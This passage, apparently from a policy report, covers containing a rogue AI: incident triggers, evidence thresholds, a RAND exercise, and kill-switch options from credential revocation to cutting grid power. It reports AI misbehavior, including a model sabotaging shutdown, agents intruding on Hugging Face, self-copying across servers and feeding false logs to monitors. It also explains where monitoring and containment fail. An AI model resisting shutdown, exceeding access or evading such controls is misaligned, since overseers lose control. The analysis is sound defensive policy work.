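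Prior consent can therefore justify short, reversible steps against the parties that agreed to them, even before anyone has fully checked the facts. For everyone else, the justification has to come from the harm the action prevents and how the decider treats them afterwards. A playbook could require members to warn non-member governments when they warn each other, and let foreign users challenge an order or claim compensation. The American bill doesn't provide for compensation. The British clauses would allow the High Court to award compensation, but only if an operator or provider applies.

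## Triggers and standards of evidence

An official authorized to shut down a data center still has to decide whether to do so. A playbook can guide that decision with two separate rules. The trigger is the event that must have happened, such as a model copying its weights to a machine that its developer doesn't control. The evidentiary threshold is how sure the official must be that it happened.

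A bad trigger leads officials to respond to the wrong kind of event, however good their information is, while a bad standard of evidence leads them to respond too late or to an event that never happened. Lawmakers have paid more attention to triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, lists its "covered incidents" but sets no standard of proof for them.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on the harm an AI system has done, on how it behaves, on what tests show it can do, or on how far it has spread. Each kind of trigger misses some real emergencies and is set off by some events that aren't emergencies.

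| Trigger | Example of a rule | A case it would miss | A case it would wrongly catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Respond after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | An escaped model that is quietly copying itself | An obedient but faulty hospital system that its operator can switch off |
| Behavior | Respond when a system resists shutdown | Many well-behaved trading agents that together cause a crash too fast for people to stop | A model that disables a shutdown script in a sealed lab test |
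| Capability | Respond when a model passes a set hacking test | A weaker model spreading across badly defended servers | A very capable model that its developer fully controls |
| Spread | Respond when copies appear in three countries | A single copy attacking a power grid from one server | A published model that thousands of people have downloaded legally |

Harm is the easiest trigger to defend in public, and existing law mostly relies on it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Under both, a company usually has to report an incident only if harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may well notice the theft, but it usually can't see what happens to the stolen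 copy, so it may never learn that the theft caused such harm.

A harm trigger also has to be quick to check. SB 53's thresholds for its most serious incidents are clear but very high: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI Act's triggers include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado consider these impractical to test under time pressure. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two member states, most of which an engineer on night duty could check.

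Behavior can give an earlier warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behavior
- acquiring resources without authorization
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in new situations
- gradual drift away from the intended behavior

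Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in real use. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but this required no emergency measure such as disconnecting a data center. If any one indicator had been enough to start an international response, governments would have been in a permanent emergency since before the paper came out. The indicators are better suited to monitoring the risk over time, which is their intended use.

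Capability triggers, like the early-warning threshold in the Venice statement, work best before an emergency. They depend on tests, and Somani and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in use than in testing. They can also miss a model with modest capabilities, such as Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from server to server in an experiment.

Spread is the closest of the four triggers to what containment is meant to stop. It works well for a closed model, because any copy outside the developer's control is abnormal and investigators can identify it by comparing files. When a model's weights are published, spread works badly as a trigger because thousands of legitimate copies already exist, and a copy made by the model would look the same as one made by a hobbyist.

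### Combining triggers

Gomez and colleagues combine several kinds of trigger in a sequence of eight checks. The sequence ends in one of three results: "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should know about it, and "discard" if neither applies.

The first two checks remove incidents that AI did not cause and those outside the framework's scope, such as military ones. Next comes a short list of events that call for escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. The remaining checks ask:

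1. whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case responders assess them together
2. how severe the harm is
3. whether containing it requires other countries
4. whether it has done irreversible harm with effects abroad
5. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share

The short list follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs when three conditions are met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting damage. Under the last condition, no single company or government would ever have all the proof, which is a good reason not to wait for it.

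They tested the framework on ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They rated five incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The framework worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The one loss-of-control case, an autonomous agent with "strategic misalignment", was rated only "alert". The test is weak evidence for a rogue AI playbook, because the researchers were testing their own framework and none of the incidents involved a model that copied itself across borders. "Escalate" also means that governments start coordinating, which requires much less justification than shutting something down.

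Two triggers for pre-authorized containment look workable. One is that a closed model's weights are running somewhere its developer did not put them. The other is that a system keeps running, or restarts elsewhere, after its operator has tried to stop it. Neither requires anyone to judge the system's goals. Both would miss accidents in which many systems interact too fast, but Gruetzemacher would leave those to automatic circuit breakers.

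### A rule for when to act

Once there is an alert, the official has to decide how much certainty is enough. A simple cost-benefit rule gives a starting point. Suppose the official is considering one measure, such as isolating a group of data centers. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *e* is the chance that containment works if the threat is real.
- *L* is the harm that successful containment would avert.
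- *C* is the cost of acting, which people pay whether or not the threat is real.

The measure averts the harm only if the threat is real and containment works, so its expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*. The official should act when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* turns this into an evidentiary threshold: act when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*).

In a hypothetical case, a rogue AI would do $1 trillion of harm, isolating the data centers would cost $10 billion, and isolation would have an even chance of containing the AI. Isolation would then prevent an expected $500 billion of harm if the AI were rogue, so it would be worth its cost whenever the probability that the AI is rogue exceeds $10 billion divided by $500 billion, or 2%. That is a very low standard of proof. At exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 such alarms would be false, and false alarms do harm of their own.

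### The value of waiting

The basic rule compares acting now with never acting, but an official can usually investigate first and act later. If *p* is 5%, acting now is worth $15 billion (0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, minus the $10 billion cost).

Suppose the official waits until the facts are certain. In 95% of cases the threat turns out not to be real, and nobody pays the $10 billion. In the other 5% the official acts, but by then containment may be less likely to work. If its chance of working is now *e₂*, waiting is worth

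0.05 × (*e₂* × $1 trillion − $10 billion)

This is more than $15 billion only if *e₂* is above 0.31. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but not if it falls to 0.2.

The break-even point depends on how likely the threat already seems. The last column of this table assumes, again purely for illustration, that the chance of successful containment halves every 12 hours.

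| Chance that the threat is real | Value of acting now | Waiting is better only if *e* stays above | Time until *e* falls that far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $0 | 0.01 | About 68 hours |
| 5% | $15 billion | 0.31 | About 8 hours |
| 10% | $40 billion | 0.41 | About 3½ hours |
| 50% | $240 billion | 0.49 | About 20 minutes |

An official who is fairly sure what to do gains little by waiting for an investigation, because it would probably only confirm the decision. Waiting is most useful when the evidence is thin and the AI is not getting much harder to contain.

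These figures make waiting look better than it is, because they are based on an investigation that ends in certainty. Real investigations often leave doubt, and they can take longer than eight hours. In July 2026, four days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p*, the chance that an alarm like this one is real, because by the strict definition no loss of control has yet occurred and there is no record from which to estimate it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority. They may be right, but that argument concerns the risk as a whole, not the chance that a particular alert is genuine. An adviser can probably give only a range for that chance. Under the figures above, the official should act if the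 range is 5% to 30% and should not act if it is 0.1% to 1%. If it is 0.5% to 20%, the rule gives no answer, and the useful question is which fact would narrow the range fastest.

*L* is a bigger problem. If the possible harm were $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.02%. Human extinction has no agreed price, and with a large enough *L* the rule would justify almost any measure on almost any evidence. One safeguard is to count only the harm that the evidence in the case makes plausible. If an agent has broken into a few servers to steal test answers, for example, *L* shouldn't include human extinction. The most severe measures could also do catastrophic harm if they went wrong, so *C* can be as hard to estimate as *L*.

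The rule also treats *C* as a single sum, although different people pay different parts of it. If a government counts only the $1 billion that falls on its own citizens and ignores the $9 billion that falls on foreigners, its threshold drops to 0.2%. A developer could err in the opposite direction. If it would pay $1 billion of the cost of a shutdown but could lose at most $5 billion in a disaster, because it would go bankrupt, it has an interest in waiting until the threat is 40% likely. Both could apply the rule correctly and still disagree about the same alert. A playbook should therefore set the thresholds in advance, counting everyone's costs, rather than leave each party to calculate its own during the crisis.

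### A graded standard

A measure can pass the basic test and still be worse than an alternative. Suppose the official could suspend only the suspect machines instead of isolating the data centers, at a cost of $1 billion and with a 0.4 chance of success. At *p* = 5%, this is worth $19 billion, compared with $15 billion for isolating the data centers. Isolation becomes the better choice only when *p* is above 9%. More severe steps therefore need stronger evidence, even if the potential harm is the same.

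Errors in estimating *p* also matter more as the cost rises. A wrong guess about a few machines is usually easy to correct, whereas a wrong guess about a national power grid may not be. Gruetzemacher requires near-certainty for the most severe shutdowns. A standard that extends his approach to milder steps could look like this:

| Step | How sure the decider must be | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
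| Warn other parties and preserve records | The alert is credible | One report from a developer, provider or victim |
| Suspend particular machines or accounts for up to 48 hours | There are reasonable grounds for suspicion | A developer's authenticated report, or the provider's own records |
| Restrict part of a cloud service or a network connection | The threat is more likely real than not | Two sources that don't rely on the same data |
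| Shut down national networks or power | The threat is almost certainly real | Agreement among several independent technical teams, including one from outside the government that wants to act |

"Independent" has to mean that organizations collected their evidence separately, not just that they agree. If a developer sends its logs to three governments and all three conclude that its model has escaped, they are still relying on one source. The connection between OpenAI and Hugging Face is a better example. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had collected its evidence before it knew about the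 other's.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a different kind of scale, with warning levels from 0 to 5, modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research. At Level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down. A scale like this could help a government decide how many specialists to keep on call. It is less suited to authorizing action against one system, because the level mostly describes AI in general. The wording also doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or only some, which a duty officer would need to know.

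### When confirmation comes too late

One objection to a graded standard is that the most dangerous system may also give responders the least time to confirm anything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 of their own scale, systems may already be in widespread use and may act too fast for people to contain them after detection. A rule that demands near-certainty before a severe measure could therefore mean that nobody ever takes one in time.

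Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than smaller ones. This seems true of a system that has taken over factories, but by then much of the damage is done. Detection and verification are harder in the first hours after a capable system escapes, when it may have done nothing visible.

Mild steps can slow the threat while the investigation continues. If a 48-hour suspension keeps the chance of successful containment from falling, waiting for confirmation is much less dangerous. The suspension can also produce evidence. Suppose the official thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is rogue, and an hour after the suspension it reappears on another company's machines. If a rogue system is 20 times as likely to do this as an innocent one, the chance that it is rogue rises to about 51%. That would be enough for the third step in the table, even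 though no new team of experts has reported.

Suspending one copy could, however, alert the others, and an adversarial system might use the 48 hours to hide. If responders know of several copies, they would do better to wait until they have found them all and then suspend them together. If a system spreads within minutes, any standard of evidence that involves people will be too slow. Lowering the standard for every severe measure would help in some of these cases, but it would make a catastrophic mistake more likely in all the others. It seems more sensible to keep the high standard for severe measures and make mild ones very easy to start.

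### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The best evidence on how officials might handle these questions comes from RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players acting as the US president's advisers face a cyberattack and learn a week later that rogue AI agents carried it out. Smith and colleagues held four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time and no preparation needed. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

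In the first turn, the attack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. By the second turn, the agents are seizing factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players revise their advice and review their first-turn recommendations.

The discussion was mostly about attribution, meaning who or what was behind the attack, because the players' plans for a Chinese attack and for a rogue AI were incompatible. If terrorists were responsible, the players would have wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. They therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner quickly and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Much of the expertise this requires is in private AI companies, and the information would have to come from the owners of the affected networks.

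Smith and colleagues report that not knowing whether more attacks were coming led players to respond more aggressively and take more disruptive preventive steps. This suggests that officials without a set standard of evidence may act on weaker evidence when they are frightened, which is a good reason to write the standard beforehand.

The exercise can't show how often officials would choose a given response, because it was a series of facilitated discussions, the researchers adjusted the scenario between runs, and they drew their findings from notes. In the second turn, players were also told definitively who was responsible, which real responders may never learn. Even then, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The week it took to identify them could have mattered more than any later decision.

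RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A joint exercise with American and Chinese players would reveal more about the hardest attribution problem, since each group would have to decide whether to believe the other.

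### Attribution in a real incident

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much responders can learn about an attack without learning who is behind it. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It identified the credentials the agents had taken, distinguished real damage from decoy activity, and recognized that the agents seemed to be running on software built for security research. But it could not identify the main model, which was a research model that OpenAI had never released. It could only guess that the agents used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model with published weights.

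Although responsible for the attack, OpenAI was no better informed at that point. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The two companies worked out what had happened only after OpenAI's own alert on July 19 gave it something to compare.

Identifying a system's owner does not establish the owner's intent. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He had OpenAI's cooperation and no particular reason to suspect it. A government that found a rival's AI in its power grid would probably want more than an assurance. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, reviewed the OpenAI models' behavior after the incident. An international playbook could name such reviewers in advance, so that a foreign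 government would not have to rely on the developer's account.

### Three difficult cases

**A state attack disguised as a rogue AI.** Suppose a government attacks another country's ports with AI agents and disguises the agents as escaped commercial ones to deny responsibility. Suspending the machines involved is the right step whoever sent the agents, and the evidence for it is strong because the attack is plainly happening. The danger is that a cooperative playbook might lead the victim to treat the attacking government as a partner and send it technical evidence. That evidence would show the attacker which intrusions the victim has detected and which it has missed.

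The playbook should therefore treat whether machines are causing harm and whether a state is directing them as separate questions. Evidence that particular machines are causing harm would be enough to suspend them. Sharing sensitive details, or asking a rival to join in wider measures, would require some evidence that no state is directing the agents. Developers' records may not provide that evidence, since Gomez and Machado found that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected them. Mistaking a rogue AI for a state attack is even more dangerous than the reverse, because a country might retaliate against a government that did nothing, so retaliation should require much stronger evidence than containment.

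A thief's AI agent can look just like an escaped one. Gomez and colleagues include "loss of developer control" on their list of triggers for immediate escalation. If officials read that phrase literally, every criminal who uses a model with published weights might qualify, because the developer has no control over anyone's copy. A playbook should instead base the trigger on whether the operator has lost control. If the thief can still direct the agent and stop it, the case is a crime, and police and the cloud provider can handle it.

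Responders often won't know at the start whether a person is controlling the agent. They could treat the incident as a crime, suspend the accounts involved and watch what happens. If the activity stops, or if a person comes back with new accounts and a ransom demand, an international response is probably unnecessary. If the agent keeps going after police have arrested the thief, it may have become a rogue AI under the usual definition, or an accomplice may be running it. That evidence would justify a wider suspension but not yet a severe measure.

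The closest real case to a developer disputing evidence of a rogue AI followed the US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although that order concerned a way around a model's safeguards, not an escaped system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company disputed whether verbal evidence could justify recalling models that customers were already using.

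The government may have had better evidence than it shared. But under the graded standard, an order with such wide effects would need two independent sources, so one government's unexplained claim would not be enough. A neutral laboratory could have tested the method on the models and reported within a day or so. Meanwhile, the government might have asked for a narrower restriction, such as closer monitoring of the requests that worried it.

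When a model appears to have escaped, its developer might say that the copies aren't its own or that its staff are running them on purpose. The developer's word should carry weight because it knows the model best, but it also has money and a reputation to protect. A fair rule would let its objection block a severe measure until an independent team had examined the evidence, but would not let it block a 48-hour suspension. To end the suspension early, the developer would have to show that team its records. The suspension would give responders two days to look for other copies, and if the developer turned out to be right, it would have lost two days on a few machines.

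## What carriers, clouds and states could do

Suspending a few machines for 48 hours is one of the milder ways to contain a rogue AI. There are many possible "kill switches", and politicians who call for one often don't specify which they mean. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system runs on to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organizations with technical control of the switch. The owner may be neither the AI's developer nor the company using it.

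CSET compares these switches to the emergency stops at refineries and chemical plants. The comparison fits a developer's own servers better than an escaped system, because a refinery has one operator who runs the whole process. An agent on rented machines could depend on a developer, a cloud provider, several carriers and a utility, none of which can see everything it is doing.

Responses at every level can be narrow or broad. A carrier can block one address or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Blocking addresses or restricting access to the model may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once.

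Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone must know before giving an order: where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A playbook written in advance can include the owners' phone numbers, but not where the incident will originate.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the measures as a ladder with six rungs: monitoring, revoking credentials or voluntarily disconnecting from the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting its grid power. The table roughly follows that order and adds three global measures that RAND has studied. Most of the speeds are rough estimates because nobody has tried the broader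 measures on a rogue AI.

| Measure | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What else it stops | Can it be undone? | Cross-border agreement needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause an agent | Developer or deployer | Seconds to minutes after an alert | Only the agent's own task | Yes, at once | None |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them | Minutes, for known credentials | Other software that uses them | Yes, by issuing new ones | A way to verify requests from abroad |
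| Shut down a model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Possibly service to all its users | Yes | None on the developer's own servers |
| Suspend machines or close a data center | Cloud provider or data center operator | Minutes if the company is willing | From one customer to everyone in the building | Usually | A contract, or an order from the host state |
| Block addresses or routes | Carriers, internet exchanges, data center operator | Minutes for one carrier; otherwise as slow as the slowest | Other customers on the same addresses | Usually within hours | Cooperation from every country with a path to the site |
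| Cut grid power | Utility or grid operator | Seconds technically, much longer legally | Everything in the building without backup power | Yes, after restarting equipment | An order from the host state; a warning to neighbors on a shared grid |
| Release a counter-AI tool | The government that built it | Unknown | Possibly any machine it enters | Perhaps not | Consent from every country it might enter |
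| Shut down the global internet | Major carriers, or the operators of the address system | Minutes to a day or more | Communications, finance, many public services | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile | Nearly all major countries |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A state with nuclear weapons | Short notice, with gaps between detonations | Power and electronics across whole regions | No, where it destroys equipment | At least a credible warning to other nuclear powers |

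Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical agent. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center, which houses many companies' machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees.

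The scenario involves a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because officials would probably feel bound by the legal obstacles in that kind of emergency. They might quickly disregard those obstacles if civilization were threatened.

### Stopping the agent, its credentials or the model

The narrowest measure is for a company to pause its own agent. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to check its agents' written reasoning and alert staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. The company also wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

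A pause requires no foreign agreement and does little harm if mistaken, but it depends on detection. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every run and caught only 8 in every run. These attacks were presumably harder to spot than most misbehavior, so the results don't measure how often monitoring would miss a real incident. Even so, a developer can't assume that nothing is wrong just because no alarm has sounded. In the Brown example, the firm's monitoring detects nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs.

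Revoking credentials can stop an agent from using other people's systems even when nobody can reach the agent. The services that issued the credentials can do this in minutes, as Hugging Face did in July. Legitimate software that shares the credentials will also stop until it gets new ones, but this is usually only a nuisance. A service in another country needs a way to verify revocation requests, because someone could easily use a false report to lock a competitor out of its accounts.

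Services can revoke only the credentials people know about. The agent in the example has created more under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list exists. Revoking the known ones would still shrink the agent's access and might reveal which accounts stay active.

A developer that shuts down a model can stop every copy on its own servers, wherever the users are. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed how far such a shutdown reaches and how many innocent customers it affects. A developer can often disable a single account instead. But a shutdown doesn't affect copies on hardware the developer doesn't control. In the example, the license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines, so the agent would keep running even if the developer canceled the license.

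This gap looks fairly easy to narrow. A developer that licenses weights for private use could require the customer to say where the model will run and to name someone at the data center who can stop it. That would save hours of searching when an ordinary firm loses control of its agent, though it would not help with stolen weights.

### Suspending machines and closing a data center

Once copies of the AI are running outside the developer's control, the company that owns or houses the machines is best placed to stop them. A cloud provider can suspend one customer's machines within minutes without affecting other customers. Suspension also usually preserves the machines' contents for investigators, whereas a sudden loss of power would erase their memory. If the provider can't tell which machines are involved, it may have to shut down part or all of the building, which would cut off hundreds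 of unrelated businesses.

Colgan and colleagues say that shutting down the facility might fail because the operator could be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, but that would take time. They regard the courts as the realistic route in the United States if private companies refuse to act.

In the example, the operator has good reasons to hesitate. The firm pays its bills and, as far as the operator knows, has broken none of its rules. Complaints from hacked hospitals might mean that the firm is a criminal, that someone has hacked the firm, or that its agent is out of control. If the operator acts on a wrong guess, it breaches its contract with the firm.

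Pre-authorization would help here, but the obvious triggers would miss the agent. One is weights running somewhere the developer did not put them, but the developer licensed this model to the firm. Another is a system that keeps running after its operator has tried to stop it, but the firm thinks everything is normal and has not tried. A playbook should therefore also let reports from victims justify a short suspension, provided that several unconnected victims have traced attacks to the same machines, so that one false report would not be enough.

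Only a contract the provider has already accepted or an order from the host country's government can compel a suspension across a border. If the agent were in a data center in Singapore, American hospitals could send their evidence directly to the operator, which could suspend the agent voluntarily. If the operator refused and had accepted no such contract, only Singapore's authorities could compel it to act. Suspending a rogue AI with machines at four providers would require four such decisions, preferably at the same time.

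### What a carrier can do

When the data center won't act, responders can try to isolate it from outside through internet routing. The internet is a collection of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Each announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass the announcements on. Routers use these announcements to choose a path for traffic. Networks exchange them using the border gateway protocol (BGP).

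A carrier therefore has three main options:

- **Block addresses:** the carrier discards traffic to or from particular addresses. This is the most precise option, since it can affect a single machine.
- **Withdraw routes:** the carrier stops announcing a path to a block of addresses, or ignores the announcement it receives. A block usually covers at least 256 addresses, so other customers may lose their connection too.
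- **Disconnect a network:** the carrier ends its connection with the whole data center or company, which cuts off everyone who relies on that link.

An engineer can make any of these changes in minutes and generally reverse it as quickly, though reversal doesn't always go smoothly. In a major outage in 2020, one carrier's network failed to act on route withdrawals from its neighbors, which prolonged the disruption.

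The main weakness is that a data center usually has several carriers. Suppose three serve the building where the agent is running, and two withdraw their routes to it. Routers elsewhere would automatically switch to the third carrier's path, as they would if a cable had broken, so the agent may be as well connected as before. If the remaining link is small, the connection might be slower, which could make it harder to move large files such as model weights, but the agent could still send instructions and stolen passwords.

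Colgan and colleagues also note that blocking every path, their fifth rung, means reaching many private parties, including transit providers (carriers that sell access to the rest of the internet), internet exchanges (places where networks connect to each other) and the colocation operator (the company that runs the building). Missing one could leave a path open, and the legal powers to compel them are "ill-suited, untested, or both". The colocation operator can see all the cables that enter its building, so one cooperative operator could help more than a dozen carriers, though carriers matter most when the operator is not cooperating.

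Unlike other measures, having carriers block traffic lets a country act when the host country refuses to. If copies of an American model were running in a Chinese data center and Beijing did nothing, the United States could tell American carriers to refuse traffic from those addresses. Because it would be controlling only its own networks, the diplomatic risk would be much smaller than that of a cyberattack on the data center. The block would give some protection to American hospitals but none to hospitals in countries that had not joined, and attacks could still reach the United States through those countries.

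An agreement to block traffic would need a standard request form, a contact at each carrier who answers at night, and a time limit after which the block ends unless someone renews it. It would also need to cover companies that run large private networks, since their traffic may never cross a public exchange.

Even a complete network block would leave the model running, and it could still do harm if it controlled equipment in the same building. Somebody would eventually have to go in and switch off the machines.

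### Cutting the power

People often ask why officials couldn't simply pull the plug. Colgan and colleagues put this on the top rung because it is the costliest and least precise measure on their ladder. It becomes relevant only if the lower rungs have failed, which could happen in four ways:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating autonomously.
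- The system has compromised the developer's own credentials and monitoring.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

A capable adversarial system could try to cause all four, so responders should not treat the combination as an unlikely coincidence.

#### The legal obstacle

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules were not written for industrial sites that must be disconnected urgently, or for buildings where what happens inside could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order under existing law, but by then the agent could have copied itself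 elsewhere.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government an emergency power over electricity, but Congress wrote it for shortages. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe it as letting the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants. The department recently used it to keep an aging Michigan plant running after the utility and grid operators had decided they no longer needed it. Using it to cut off a customer because of what its computers were doing would be very different, and a court might well reject such an order.

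Newer orders from the department come closer. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that they allow grid operators to direct large power users, including data centers, to switch to their own generators when electricity is short. In early July, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but it never required them to. So a grid operator can already have a fast way to contact data centers and some authority to take them off the grid. But these orders are meant to keep data centers running on other power, and a shutdown would have to stop them.

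#### The practical obstacles

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

An escaped AI system is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host the system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A utility can cut power to a building, but it doesn't know what each customer inside is running. An American utility also can't cut power to any machines the agent has outside the United States.

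Backup power could defeat the order even when everyone knows the address. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, has had several incidents of this general kind:

- **July 2024:** a transmission line failed, and the grid abruptly lost about 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats this event, which the North American grid reliability organization NERC investigated, as a precedent for the one in 2026.
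- **Summer 2025:** a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, cites Virginia's environmental agency for the fact that the data centers it served used backup power for several days.
- **July 22, 2026:** another line fault caused data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives the loss of demand as 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such event in PJM's history.

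The 2025 fire is the most discouraging of the three for anyone hoping to stop a rogue AI by cutting its power. Backup power that lasts several days gives the AI far more time than it would need to copy itself, if it can do so at all. Some new data centers will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply.

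Responders could also send people to shut down the generators, but anyone who can get into the building to do that can also turn off the machines, which would be quicker and more precise. Cutting grid power is most useful when the operator resists, but an operator who resists also controls the generators. This is probably why Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop.

The 2026 incident also shows that suddenly disconnecting data centers can affect other electricity users. A grid has to keep supply and demand closely balanced, so a sudden drop in demand disturbs voltage and frequency. TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026) ("Trouble at the world's largest data center cluster"), citing Reuters, reports that the loss was about 3% of PJM's demand and that the effects extended from Washington to Chicago. The grid returned to normal in about 10 minutes. One data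 center going offline would matter much less, and a planned disconnection would give the grid operator time to adjust. But a government that wanted to cut off a whole cluster should first warn the grid operator and any neighboring country on the same grid.

#### Limits of the Brown paper

Colgan and colleagues describe their paper as a diagnosis, not a proposal, and restrict it to authority inside the United States. They leave out international coordination and controls built into the model. Chinese officials very likely have much quicker legal means of cutting power to a building, and British officials might too. Colgan and colleagues also set aside agents that could move to new machines faster than officials could find them and issue an order. They say pulling the plug is unlikely to work against such agents.

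They criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out that decision. The criticism applies to most of the American bills. The rejected British clauses, which included rules on equipment and exercises, would have addressed part of it.

If officials tried every step of the ladder in the example, the operator of the colocation data center would probably be the one to end the incident. The firm's monitoring shows nothing, the list of credentials is incomplete, and the developer has no control over the agent. Carriers could cut the agent's connection only if all of them took part, and the backup generators might outlast a power cut. The operator could disconnect the leased machines in minutes if it knew which ones they were and believed it was allowed to. A playbook could help in this case mainly by giving the operator that permission.

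### Three global options

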